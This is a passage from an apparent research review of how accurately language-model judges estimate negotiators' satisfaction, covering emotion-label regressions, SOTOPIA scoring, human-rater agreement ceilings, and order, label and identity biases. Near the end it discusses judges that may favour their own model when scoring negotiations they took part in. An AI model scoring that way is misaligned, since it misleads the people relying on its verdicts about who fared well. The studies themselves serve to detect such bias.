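| GPT-4o with some hand-labelled examples | 25.0% |
| The same, with "compassion" and "neutral" as labels | 25.8% |
| The same, with the earlier messages | 26.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the change from T5 to GPT-4o. The fit was best for buyers' feelings about the process and the relationship. Rakshit and colleagues report that the labels explain almost half of the variation there, but elsewhere in the paper they put the best cases at almost 40%.

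Luck accounts for little of this. Six free weights fitted to 406 disputes would explain about 1.5% of the variation by chance, or 3% if each party's emotions had separate weights. The labels leave out the terms the parties agreed to, so a judge that also read those terms might do better.

But GPT-4o only labelled emotions, and a formula fitted to the parties' own reports of satisfaction turned those labels into satisfaction estimates. The constant b₀ makes the formula's errors average zero among the buyers it was fitted to, and a separate constant does the same for sellers, so the fitting removes any average bias towards one role. A judge that had to estimate satisfaction without seeing the reports would have no such correction and could rate every seller a point too high.

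A regression can also make use of wrong labels, such as a "fear" label that really tracks annoyance, but a judge that called an annoyed seller frightened would be mistaken. GPT-4o's fear label correlated at 0.36 with the frustration the parties reported. When Hale and Gratch later compared GPT-4.1's labels with those of human readers on 50 messages from sellers, agreement was moderate for anger (0.58) and almost absent for fear (0.03). The two results aren't directly comparable because the model and prompt were different.

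### Why the quieter party loses out

The formulas fitted buyers better than sellers, which matters for fairness even though the errors average zero in both roles. A regression tends to predict scores that are closer to the average for a party's role than the true scores are. On average, the predicted distance from that average is the true distance multiplied by R².

Suppose R² is 0.5 for buyers and 0.2 for sellers (illustrative values), and a dispute leaves each party two points less satisfied than usual for their role.

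| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| True distance from the role's average | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Predicted distance, on average | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Level error | +1.0 | +1.6 |

The judge overestimates how happy both parties are, but it overestimates the seller more, which gives a gap error of 0.6 in the seller's favour. As with the overrated party in the Nash example, this works against the seller, because a mediator who relied on the scores would try to placate the buyer and overlook an equally unhappy seller. The error reverses in disputes that go unusually well, so it would not show up in an average over all disputes.

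Sellers may be harder to read because they show less of what they feel. Buyers began the disputes angrier than sellers, and Rakshit and colleagues suggest that sellers were following the norms of customer service, which call for staying pleasant with an angry customer. When sellers stayed pleasant, the buyer's anger tended to fade and the parties usually settled, whereas talks collapsed more often when sellers responded angrily. Staying pleasant also leaves less evidence that the seller minded the buyer's anger.

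Something similar could happen between cultures. Hale and colleagues draw on a theory that people in some cultures respond to an insult with open anger, while people in others stop showing any emotion. A judge that looks for anger would miss more of the second group's dissatisfaction. Rakshit and colleagues found little sign that gender or culture distorted their results, so this is a risk to test for, not yet a known bias. Tone can also mislead a judge when the outcome stays the same, but showing this takes a different kind of experiment.

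### Campers and angry customers

Recognised emotion was much less informative about the campsite negotiations. Chawla and colleagues found a correlation of −0.217 between the anger T5 detected in a player's messages and that player's satisfaction, so detected anger accounted for about 5% of the variation in satisfaction. Rakshit and colleagues contrast this with their own best cases and argue that disputes carry more emotional information than deals.

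People making a deal are looking for a gain and can often find another partner if the talks fail, whereas people in a dispute are already tied to each other and are arguing about a past wrong. Hale and colleagues cite research in which anger brought concessions in deal-making but retaliation in disputes. About 19% of the jersey disputes ended without agreement, compared with 3% of the campsite negotiations. Participants in the campsite negotiations also rated their satisfaction at 4.17 out of 5 on average, so there was less unhappiness to detect.

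But the contrast between 5% and almost half exaggerates the difference. The 5% is for one emotion labelled by an old model, T5, while the higher figure is for all the emotions together, labelled by a newer model, in the part of the questionnaire where they worked best. The two settings look much alike when T5 labels the emotions in both. Chawla and colleagues also fitted a fuller regression with personality, demographic details and T5's labels for both players, which explained 12.5% of the variation in satisfaction. Personality and demographic details alone explained 2.4%. In the disputes, T5's labels explained an average of 11.2%.

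That comparison is also rough, because the questions differed and the two teams converted T5's output into scores differently. Still, it suggests that much of the improvement came from the better model and not from the angrier conversations. Running GPT-4o's labels on the campsite dialogues would help separate the two effects. When Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly how satisfied campers were, its answers had a correlation of about 0.3 with the campers' satisfaction, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. A better model may therefore not be enough when people are polite and mostly content.

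### Asking the model for the answer

Several recent studies have a model estimate a person's rating directly, without fitting a formula first. Most are about counselling, chatbots or robots. They show how well models judge feelings, but because each uses only one person's report per conversation, they can't show whether a model judges one party more accurately than the other.

The largest test, *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses 793 text-based counselling sessions with 82 clients in China. After each session, the client used five-point scales to rate agreement on goals, the usefulness of the tasks and the bond with the counsellor. Language models then predicted these ratings from the transcript. The last row of the table, calculated from the spread of the clients' ratings, shows how a program would do if it predicted the average rating for every client.

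| | Goals: correlation | Goals: squared error | Tasks: correlation | Tasks: squared error | Bond: correlation | Bond: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors | 0.30 | 1.36 | 0.30 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 2.03 | 0.48 | 1.62 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.42 | 2.36 | 0.49 | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Average score for everyone | none | 1.04 | none | 1.12 | none | 0.86 |

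Both models' ratings followed the clients' ratings more closely than the counsellors' did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the counsellors filled in their own version of the questionnaire, about how they saw the session, and weren't trying to guess the clients' answers.

GPT-4o did much worse on squared error. Its ratings on goals were typically off by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale, while giving every client the average rating would have been off by about 1.0. So GPT-4o had some idea which clients were happier than others but a poor idea of how happy they were. The invented sales in the first section illustrated the same difference between correlation and level error. Li and colleagues improved on the general models by training a small model on the clients' ratings and on explanations that experts had edited. Its correlations were more than 70% higher than the counsellors'.

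In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had five models predict what 25 older adults in Sweden reported after talking with a robot. The models gave their ratings as if they were the robot, but dropping this role made no detectable difference. Correlations between predicted and reported satisfaction ranged from 0.18 to 0.65, and the more capable models did better. All five models overestimated satisfaction, by between 0.27 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 0.77 points (GPT-4o-mini) on a five-point scale. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 underestimated the same people's enjoyment by 0.67 points.

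The narrow range of the models' scores is a bigger problem when comparing two parties. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.72, compared with 1.12 for people's own answers. Even at the best correlation, 0.65, a true difference of two points between two people would appear as a difference of about 0.8 points in a model's scores on average, so lopsided outcomes would look fairly even.

The models were worst at judging whether the conversation had felt strange. The stranger people said it felt, the more comfortable the models rated them, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.67. Lockwood and colleagues think the models mistook engagement for comfort. This question runs in the opposite direction from the others, so an error in reversing its scale would produce the same pattern. I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it. A live trial gives it some support that doesn't depend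 on reversing the scale. Four people rated strangeness at 3.5 out of 5 on average and Claude rated it at 1.25, though all four were members of the laboratory.

Two other tests support the same conclusion. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked four judges whether users of an AI research assistant had liked particular pieces of its output. The judges saw the same papers and activity as the users, plus six worked examples. Two-thirds of the pieces in the test were liked, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time, and no judge reliably beat that. In a pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), the best of three human annotators predicted people's preferences with 72.2% accuracy over seven conversations. Picking the best model for each conversation, which inflates the models' score, gave 66.5%. Seven conversations are too few to conclude that people do better than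 models, but the text seems to contain information that the models missed.

One possible cause is that models learn from how feelings look to other people. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested emotion models trained on observers' labels on new recordings. The models predicted other observers' labels well. They were unreliable at predicting speakers' own reports in one collection of monologues, but did better in another where speakers and observers agreed more.

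The jersey disputes and the campsite negotiations both include reports from both parties to each conversation. A researcher could give those transcripts to a current model, ask it to estimate each party's satisfaction, and calculate the gap error directly. That would be more informative for this purpose than another study of one person and a chatbot.

### Proposals that both sides had to accept

Researchers can also test a model's idea of what is good for people by letting them refuse what it proposes. In Yang and Nyarko's study, people could refuse the replacement deals that GPT-4.1 drafted. A draft that helped the buyer at the seller's expense should fail, because the seller could refuse it and keep the old deal. Requiring both people to accept therefore tests the model's estimates for both sides at once.

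The experiment, run in January 2026, randomly assigned 344 people to negotiate with or without a second stage of interviews and redrafting. In the scenario, a geography teacher was selling a web domain, bought by mistake, to the owner of a small business. GPT-4.1 had three minutes to interview each person. It could see the agreement and the chat but not each player's confidential instructions, although players could paste in whatever they liked.

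The timing gives people a reason to be honest. A buyer who needs the domain for an imminent product launch will hide the deadline while the price is still being negotiated, since the seller could hold out for more. Once they have a deal to fall back on, the seller can no longer use the deadline to raise the price, and may want a quick sale too. In the interviews, people therefore reveal some of the private facts that a judge reading only the public messages lacks.

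There is some evidence that models use such interviews well. In Bergen and Kraus (2026), *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, 38 students prepared for a dispute between housemates by talking to GPT-4o or to a professional mediator. GPT-4o's estimates of the students' preferences and attitudes had a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. But the interview may also have changed the preferences and attitudes it was meant to measure. Students who talked to GPT-4o came to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a person came to rate them as less important. GPT-4o's messages also contained affirming remarks about twice as often as the mediators' messages. Bergen and Kraus later reduced the affirmation to the human level by changing the prompts.

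In the domain sale, 139 of 150 people accepted the new draft. Earlier software for improving finished deals had much less success. In a study of one such system cited by Yang and Nyarko, only 21 of 163 pairs with a wasteful deal ended up with a better one, though people had to reopen the negotiation themselves.

So GPT-4.1 rarely proposed something that either person thought was worse than the existing deal. Since it left the price alone in nearly every case, it also rarely had to weigh one side's loss against the other's gain. Yang and Nyarko compare acceptance by gender and find no difference, but don't compare buyers with sellers. If most of the 11 refusals came from one role, that would suggest the drafts favoured the other.

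The larger problem is that the control pairs received no second proposal, so we don't know how many people would have accepted a standard list of sensible terms written without an interview. Such a list might have done nearly as well, since 70 of the 75 drafts dealt with payment or closing dates and 65 with the transfer of the domain. The players also knew in advance that the system was looking for "win-win improvements", and their bonus depended on the quality of the whole agreement, so a longer contract may have seemed safer.

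The interviews contain signs that individual answers mattered. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people with a clear or mixed view wanted it. A draft that included it by default would have offered many people something they did not want. Giving some pairs a draft based on another pair's interviews would show how much the personal information contributed, because the drafts would look equally polished.

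The 0.74-point rise in satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11) has the same weakness as the acceptance rate. Nobody rated the first deal before seeing the second, so the study can't show how much any one person's satisfaction changed.

Fixed payoffs would make the gains easier to check. Hale and Gratch used them in their version of the jersey dispute, where GPT-4o played the buyer and a person played the seller. Their AI mediator, built on GPT-5, was told how both sides had divided their points. Compared with human novices, it helped sellers score more when the two sides wanted different things and so had more to trade. The results for buyers and for the joint score in those cases were not statistically significant. Because the mediator already had the preferences, the study tests only whether a model can use them and leaves open whether it can work them out.

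Yang and Nyarko also asked people how satisfied they thought their counterpart was, which gives a benchmark that a model judge could try to beat. Almost everyone in the study was also someone's counterpart, so the average guess should equal average satisfaction if people guess accurately. In the control pairs, the average guess was 5.64 and average satisfaction was 4.90. Even after a whole negotiation together, people overestimated their counterpart's satisfaction by about three-quarters of a point on average.

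## Tests against outside human raters

Researchers check language model judges against outside raters who only read the transcript, because they can collect these ratings for any negotiation, including simulated ones with no real parties to ask. However, if people misjudge how satisfied someone is after negotiating with them, an outside rater will probably do no better. High agreement shows that the judge rates conversations much as people do, but both can be wrong about how satisfied the parties were.

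*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a dispute that shows how a human rater and a model could make the same mistake. Three villagers, all played by AI agents, argue over 34 dead sheep worth about 50,000 yuan. Jian was minding the sheep for their owner, Zhang, when they ate chemically treated corn outside Jiang's shed. By the end of the bargaining, Jian offers 23,500 yuan, which is 47% of the loss, and Jiang offers 6,500. Zhang, who said earlier that bearing 15% of the loss would be acceptable, accepts both offers. But the two payments total only 30,000 yuan, so Zhang bears 40% of the loss. If a human rater and a model both relied on the 15% figure, they would agree with each other but overestimate how well Zhang did.

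### Seven scores for each character

Many later studies use a scoring scheme that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *SOTOPIA* (2023). In SOTOPIA, two characters, played by models or people, each have a private goal and talk for up to 20 turns. In one scenario, an antique chair is for sale at $100. The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90. After the conversation, a judge gives each character seven scores, for goal completion, financial and material benefits, the effect on the relationship, believability, knowledge gained, secrets kept and social rules followed.

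To test GPT-4 as the judge, Zhou and colleagues had crowdworkers rate about 200 randomly chosen conversations, with two raters for each. GPT-4 and the raters could see both characters' goals. The three scores in the table come closest to measuring how well off a character ended up.

| | Range | GPT-4's correlation with raters, model-played characters | The same, human-played characters | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
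|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.382 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.714 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.161 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the raters' agreement averaged 0.503 across all seven scores, which they call moderate. The raters nearly always agreed about secrets (0.95) and usually about social rules (0.746), which raises the average. They probably agreed on these two because most characters did nothing wrong and scored close to the maximum of zero. The average for the three scores in the table is 0.419.

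This version of kappa sorts the ratings into five bands and assumes that two raters would pick the same band by chance a fifth of the time. A kappa of 0.161 means that two people put a character's relationship score in the same band only about a third of the time. They agreed about half the time on goals and about three-quarters of the time on financial benefits. Only 43 of the 235 people who applied to be raters passed the qualifying test, which rejected those whose ratings didn't track the researchers' own.

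When GPT-4 disagreed with the raters, it was more likely to score a character too high than too low. This may be partly because the raters saw worked examples of good and bad scoring, while the instructions printed for GPT-4 contain none. According to one example, merely reaching an agreement should add 0 or 1 to the relationship score, not 5. But describing each part of the scale to GPT-4 in words didn't help. Its correlation on goals stayed at 0.71, and its correlation on financial benefits fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.57.

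Goal completion is the score that GPT-4 and people agree on most, but it isn't quite a measure of welfare. If the chair sells for $85, both characters miss their targets by $5, even if the buyer would have paid $150. A party that sets itself an easy target will score higher than one that sets a hard target and gets the same result.

The score can also depend on who deserves the credit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, describe a dialogue in which Ethan wants Benjamin to take his turns faster in a board game. Benjamin suggests a one-minute limit unprompted, so Ethan gets the faster game. Ethan's goal score is still 0 out of 1, which Wang and colleagues say is because Benjamin came up with the solution. That scoring is reasonable for judging Ethan's social skill, but it poorly reflects how things turned out for him.

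### When one party is a person

GPT-4's correlation with the raters on financial benefits was 0.62 for characters played by models but only 0.34 for characters played by people. If GPT-4 is less accurate at scoring characters played by people, this matters when a judge scores both sides of a negotiation between a person and an AI agent.

Suppose the raters put a person and an AI agent each two points below average on financial benefits, and the judge's scores are spread as widely as the raters'. With correlations of 0.34 for the person and 0.62 for the agent, the judge would on average put the person 0.7 points below average and the agent 1.2 points below. It would understate both losses, but the person's by about half a point more, as with the sellers in the jersey disputes.

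But the drop has several possible causes. Only 42 of the rated conversations involved people, so the smaller drop on relationships, from 0.56 to 0.49, could easily be chance. The drop on financial benefits is harder to explain by chance, but the people played only scenarios that Zhou and colleagues had chosen because they were difficult for models, while the models' conversations covered the full range. The raters may also have agreed with each other less about the conversations involving people, which would lower the correlation however well GPT-4 rated them. The published agreement figures don't separate the two groups.

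If the drop is real, one plausible reason is that people wrote less, averaging 16.8 words per turn compared with GPT-4's 45.5, which leaves a judge with less evidence. Rating people and models in the same scenarios, and reporting the raters' agreement for each group, would do much to settle the question.

### What legal experts could agree on

The villagers' quarrel comes from a much larger simulation, in which AI agents act out mediations based on 330 real civil disputes in China. At the end of each mediation, the judge takes the role of each party in turn and rates that party's satisfaction on a five-level scale. It also rates, as an outside observer, how far the parties have reached a consensus and how likely they are to end up in court.

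To check all three measures, Chen and colleagues had three legal experts rate 50 cases for each. Three models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus) rated the same cases. The table gives the kappas.

| | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.344 | 0.529 | 0.613 |
| Models with the experts' majority vote | 0.229 to 0.358 | 0.519 to 0.541 | 0.672 to 0.704 |
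| Models with one another | 0.409 to 0.557 | 0.820 to 0.905 | 0.679 to 0.765 |

Consensus and litigation risk describe the dispute as a whole. Both leave evidence in the text, such as a settled sum or a threat to sue, but neither shows who came out ahead. Satisfaction is the only one of the three that describes a particular party, and it was the hardest for both the experts and the models. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) reports a similar split for interactive stories, where its judges differed from people much more on how the experience felt than on whether the story made sense.

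The satisfaction scores for DeepSeek-V3 (0.358) and the experts (0.344) aren't comparable, because the first row of the table compares individual experts with each other, while the second compares each model with a majority vote of three experts. A vote removes some of the experts' individual errors, so it is easier to match.

On consensus (the last row), the models agree with one another far more than with the experts, so they must often differ from the experts in the same direction. Polling several models may therefore fail to correct a judge's errors, and their shared verdict would look more certain than it is.

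Because the parties were AI agents, they had no real satisfaction to report. The experts give a second reading of the script, which can help check whether the judge's reading is sensible but can't show that it is true.

### Judges that rarely call a tie

Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, asked for a simpler judgment. In their simulation, an AI agent with an assigned personality, such as anxious or disagreeable, books a hotel or restaurant through an AI assistant. A judge reads two of these dialogues, each with a different version of the assistant, and decides which would have satisfied the user more, or calls a tie. Because the user is simulated, the researchers describe the result as an observer's judgment of "presumed satisfaction". The study covers only the user's side, so it can't show whether a judge favours one party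 over the other.

Two human annotators judged each of 175 pairs of dialogues, and so did Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini.

| | Judge with annotator (average of two judges) | Annotator with annotator |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 59.0% (kappa 0.337) | 47.4% (kappa 0.189) |
| Ratings without ties | 76.3% (kappa 0.525) | 65.1% (kappa 0.304) |

So the annotators agreed with the judges more often than with each other. Excluding ties, the judges' agreement with annotators rose to 83.2% on pairs where both judges picked the same dialogue. Those pairs were probably easier to judge, so the higher figure doesn't mean that a second judge makes the first more accurate.

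Shoaeinaeini and colleagues also point out that the two annotators agreed with each other against a judge in only seven or eight of the 175 pairs. But the annotators agreed on only about 83 pairs, so a better summary is that when they did agree, the judge contradicted them about one time in ten.

The annotators and the models differed most clearly over ties. Annotators called a tie in 22% of ratings, GPT-5-mini in 7.4% of pairs and Gemma 4 in 0.6% of pairs (one of 175). Gemma 4 disagreed with the annotators in about 141 of 350 ratings, and more than half of those disagreements involved a tie, almost always one that the annotator had called.

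A judge with this habit tends to name a winner even when two parties have done equally well. If it picks at random, the mistakes cancel out over many deals, but if something irrelevant tips the choice, such as whose name comes first, every even deal adds to the same party's apparent advantage. A human check that leaves out ties would never detect this, because it leaves out the cases where the problem occurs.

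### The ceiling that human disagreement sets

It may seem odd that a judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another. But suppose that one of two dialogues is clearly better, and that each annotator independently picks it 80% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A judge that always picks the better dialogue agrees with each annotator 80% of the time. It disagrees with an annotator only when the annotator makes a mistake, whereas two annotators can disagree because of a mistake by either one.

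The same pattern appears in other kinds of judging. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) had three people and a model fill in the same checklist for 100 pairs of responses. The model's kappas with the three people were 0.693, 0.596 and 0.700, two of which were higher than the people's agreement with one another, 0.619.

We can estimate the highest agreement any judge could reach with the annotators from how often they agreed with each other. In the hotel and restaurant study, annotators agreed 65.1% of the time when neither called a tie. If their errors were independent and all pairs were equally hard, each annotator picked the better dialogue about 77.5% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with them 77.5% of the time, and this ceiling would be lower if some pairs were harder than others. The two judges reached 76.3%, which is so close to the ceiling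 that we couldn't use these ratings to distinguish them from a much better judge.

Agreement with human ratings also doesn't show whether a judge is accurate or just shares the raters' prejudices. If a friendly tone misleads 80% of raters about who did well in a certain kind of dispute, a judge misled the same way will agree with 80% of them, and an accurate judge will agree with only 20%. Choosing the judge that agrees more with the raters would then mean choosing the worse judge for those disputes.

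For scores on a scale, the ceiling depends on how many raters the researchers average. If r is the correlation between two raters and k is the number of raters, and their errors are independent, then

highest possible correlation = √(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

In the mediation study, the experts' satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.356 with one another. A perfect judge could therefore reach a correlation of about 0.60 with a single expert, 0.79 with the average of three and 0.92 with the average of ten. The models' correlations with the three experts' majority vote were all far below 0.79, at 0.481 for GPT-4o, 0.376 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.303 for GLM-4-Plus. By the same reasoning, a fourth expert would reach about 0.47 against the other three, so GPT-4o did about as well as another expert would, and the other two models probably did worse.

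This calculation is rough, because a majority vote isn't an average and 50 cases is a small sample. But it shows that low agreement between people doesn't necessarily explain a judge's low agreement with them. The judges in the booking study were near their ceiling, but the models in the mediation study were not. Averaging more raters would raise the ceiling and reveal differences between judges, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most raters share.

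### Newer checks of SOTOPIA-style scoring

GPT-4's results from 2023 don't automatically apply to the models that replaced it. In the original study, Llama 2's goal completion scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with human raters' scores under the same scoring scheme. Yet researchers often cite the old validation to support using newer models. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) cites it to justify using GPT-4o as a judge, although the original study tested an early version of GPT-4. The paper also tries Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 as judges and acknowledges that nobody had validated them against human ratings in SOTOPIA. All three judges gave the highest scores to the same training method, but their absolute scores differed.

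Newer models don't always match human ratings more closely. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) found that o4-mini's ratings were closer to people's than those of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4. GPT-5.1 reported too few misunderstandings and persistent disagreements, while Claude Opus 4 reported too many problems of most kinds. The task was to find faults in conversations, not to score welfare, but a judge that misses a lasting disagreement could easily overrate how satisfied the parties are.

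The highest correlations come from Wang and colleagues, whose judge correlated with human ratings of 100 dialogues at 0.930 for goal achievement and 0.946 for the change in the relationship. These are much better than GPT-4's figures in 2023, and some of the improvement is probably real.

The relationship figure is surprisingly high, though, given how little the 2023 raters agreed on that score. By the formula above, a judge can reach 0.946 against an average of three raters only if the raters correlate with each other at about 0.74 or more. Either the new raters found relationships much easier to score than the earlier raters did, or the judge shared some of the new raters' mistakes.

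Another way to avoid the ceiling is to do without human raters. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran 22 games whose rules determine each player's result, then had a judge score the players with the SOTOPIA scheme. When two players met, the judge's scores and the rules favoured the same player 92.5% of the time, counting a tie in the judge's scores as half an agreement. This is good evidence that a judge can rank players correctly when there is a definite result. But the transcript of a game usually shows who won, so the judge didn't have to work out what the result was worth to anyone. The transcripts of most negotiations show less clearly how well each party did.

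These correlations don't show whether the judge's scores are too high or too low on average. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports average goal scores from both GPT-4o and human raters for three trained agents, so the difference is easy to calculate.

| Agent | GPT-4o's score | Human score | Level error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | +1.43 | 0.674 |
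| GOAL-RL | 7.21 | 5.80 | +1.41 | 0.754 |
| SOTOPIA-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | +1.92 | 0.866 |

GPT-4o overrates all three agents by well over a point on a ten-point scale. Its scores correlate best with human ratings for SOTOPIA-RL, but it also overrates that agent the most, perhaps partly because Yu and colleagues trained the agent on rewards derived from GPT-4o's scores. Human raters scored SOTOPIA-RL 0.48 points higher than SOTOPIA-π, while GPT-4o scored it 0.97 points higher. If the two agents negotiated with each other and these errors stayed the same, GPT-4o would overstate SOTOPIA-RL's advantage by about half a point.

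## Experiments on speaking order, labels and identity

A role swap can reveal a judge's prejudice even if its human raters share it. The experimenter takes a finished negotiation, changes a detail that doesn't affect how well anyone did, such as which party the transcript calls "Party A", and has the judge score it again.

Suppose the bike sale calls the seller Party A, and the judge gives the seller 60 and the buyer 50. With the labels exchanged, it gives the seller 54 and the buyer 56. The seller's lead has gone from +10 to −2, and half of that change is the label's share of the gap error:

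(10 − (−2)) / 2 = 6

So the name "Party A" adds six points for whoever has it. Averaging the two leads, which gives +4, removes the label's effect, but the result may be wrong for other reasons. For example, a judge that always scores sellers too high would do so in both readings, so swapping the labels wouldn't reveal the error. A judge's scores also vary from one reading to the next, so a single pair of readings is weak evidence.

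Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, used this logic to catalogue 12 judge biases. They change one thing in a prompt and count how often the verdict stays the same. In one test, they tell the judge that the writer of an answer is, for example, Black, female or homosexual. But the writer of an answer isn't a party with something to gain or lose. None of the studies here swaps the names, genders, dialects or roles of two negotiators and measures the change in their welfare scores, so none measures the gap error directly. In the closest studies, the model judges who won an argument, how good a piece of work is or how guilty a defendant is.

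### The order of answers and the order of speakers

A judge that compares two transcripts may prefer whichever it reads first. When researchers had a Gemma model compare negotiations from the buyer's side, they showed the transcripts in random order for this reason. This bias is easy to test because the transcripts can be swapped without changing either one. It affects which deal looks better, but not which party seems to have done better within a deal.

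A judge may also favour the party who speaks first in a conversation. Scoring one transcript at a time doesn't prevent this, since every conversation has a first speaker. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies nine tests from the catalogue to newer judges and points out that five of them make no sense for a reward model, which typically scores each response alone. Those five change the order of the responses or refer to them by label. A reward model that scored whole negotiations one at a time would also avoid answer-order bias, but it could still favour whoever spoke first.

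Speaker order is much harder to change, because each message answers the one before. In the bike sale, the buyer's agent opened by advertising for a bicycle of any kind. The advertisement would make no sense as a reply to the seller's agent, so reversing the order would require a new conversation, which might end differently. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) ran debates between three AI agents in all six speaking orders. All the agents leaned further right in the early rounds when the Republican agent spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did, but the difference had mostly gone by the closing remarks. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong model debated with two weaker ones, and its influence on the group's final answer was 21 percentage points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last.

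A first speaker who gets a higher score may therefore really have ended up better off. To conclude that the difference is a bias, a researcher needs either exact payoffs for both conversations or a change that doesn't alter the text.

The effects of labels and speaking order can also be hard to tell apart. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged anonymised conversations in which "Speaker A" was always the model that spoke first. If a judge favoured Speaker A in transcripts like these, the cause could be the label or the fact that Speaker A spoke first. Assigning the labels at random would separate these effects.

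### Reversing the sides in an argument

Han, Zheng and Tang (2025), in *Debate-to-Detect*, tested both speaking order and side labels. In their system, two teams of GPT-4o agents argue over whether a news item is real or fake. Five GPT-4o judges then score the teams, each on one criterion: factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity or ethics. Each judge divides seven points between the teams, and because the total of 35 is odd, there is always a winner.

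The team arguing that the item is real is called "Affirmative" and normally speaks first. Han and colleagues reversed the speaking order for 100 fake and 100 real items. In a separate test, they kept the usual order but renamed the "Affirmative" and "Negative" teams "Supporter" and "Skeptic".

| Change | Same winner, score moved by 5 points or less | Same winner, score moved by 5 to 10 points | Different winner |
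|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking order reversed | 183 | 5 | 12 |
| Teams renamed | 190 | 1 | 9 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the system is robust, which seems fair for detecting fake news, since the winner stayed the same in at least 94% of cases. But counting shifts of up to five points as small is generous when comparing two parties. The teams share a fixed total, so a five-point change in one team's score changes the gap between them by ten. A result of 20 to 15 could become 15 to 20 and still count as a small shift. All 21 changes of winner involved shifts of five points or less.

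The shifts are also absolute values, so they don't show whether the team that spoke first tended to gain. Reversing the order probably meant generating a new debate, in which case some of the shift comes from the debaters and some from chance. Running the same debates twice with nothing changed would show how large that part is. The second test gave both teams new names, which have connotations of their own. Swapping the old names would have shown more directly whether "Affirmative" was an advantage.

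In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Language models wrote an argument for each party, and 20 judge set-ups (some of them the same model with more or less reasoning) chose a winner. Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments without changing the wording, which avoids the problem of regenerated text.

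The winner changed in between 11% and 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of these changes were not due to order, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second reading. When given no arguments, the judges gave their usual answer to a case between 71% and 97% of the time. A judge that gives its usual answer with probability p will contradict itself on two readings with probability 2p(1 − p). The third column of the table gives a range because p differs from case to case and only the average is known. The last two columns are calculated from the published reversal rates and the share of wins for the party presented first.

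| Judge | Winner changed | Expected from inconsistency alone | Changed in favour of whoever came first | Changed in favour of whoever came second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (more reasoning) | 11.2% | 8–15% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more reasoning) | 18.1% | 3–6% | 2.6% | 15.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 12–21% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 57.8% | 28–40% | 30.2% | 27.6% |

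Gemini's reversals were no more frequent than its ordinary inconsistency would produce, so order may not have affected it. GPT-5-nano was the least stable judge, but its reversals went in both directions about equally often and would mostly cancel out over many disputes. Mistral Small is more worrying for fairness, because nearly all its reversals helped the party presented second.

In the results table, seven of the 20 set-ups show a statistically significant preference for one position, though the text gives the number as eight. Two favoured the first party and five the second, so the first party doesn't have a general advantage. The true number may be higher than seven because the test includes the many decisions that didn't depend on order. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result narrowly missed significance, but of the 21 decisions it reversed when the order changed, about 18 went to whoever came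 second, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 tries.

The appeals were hard cases with no agreed answer, and the judges chose a winner instead of scoring anyone's welfare. The same weakness would probably matter most in negotiations where the parties did about equally well, because a small effect is enough to change the verdict.

### When one party is the judge's own model

Researchers often have a model judge negotiations that it took part in, which raises the concern that it will favour itself. In the fundraising games described earlier, for example, Grok 4.1 Fast was both the judge and the most successful holder.

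Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to separate favouritism from quality. When a judge prefers its own essay, the essay may be better, or the judge may like the familiar style. So they had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeat this 30 times. The elements were ready-made sentences, so the selections contained none of the model's own wording. The models still had recognisable preferences, and a simple program could match a selection to the right model 51% of the time.

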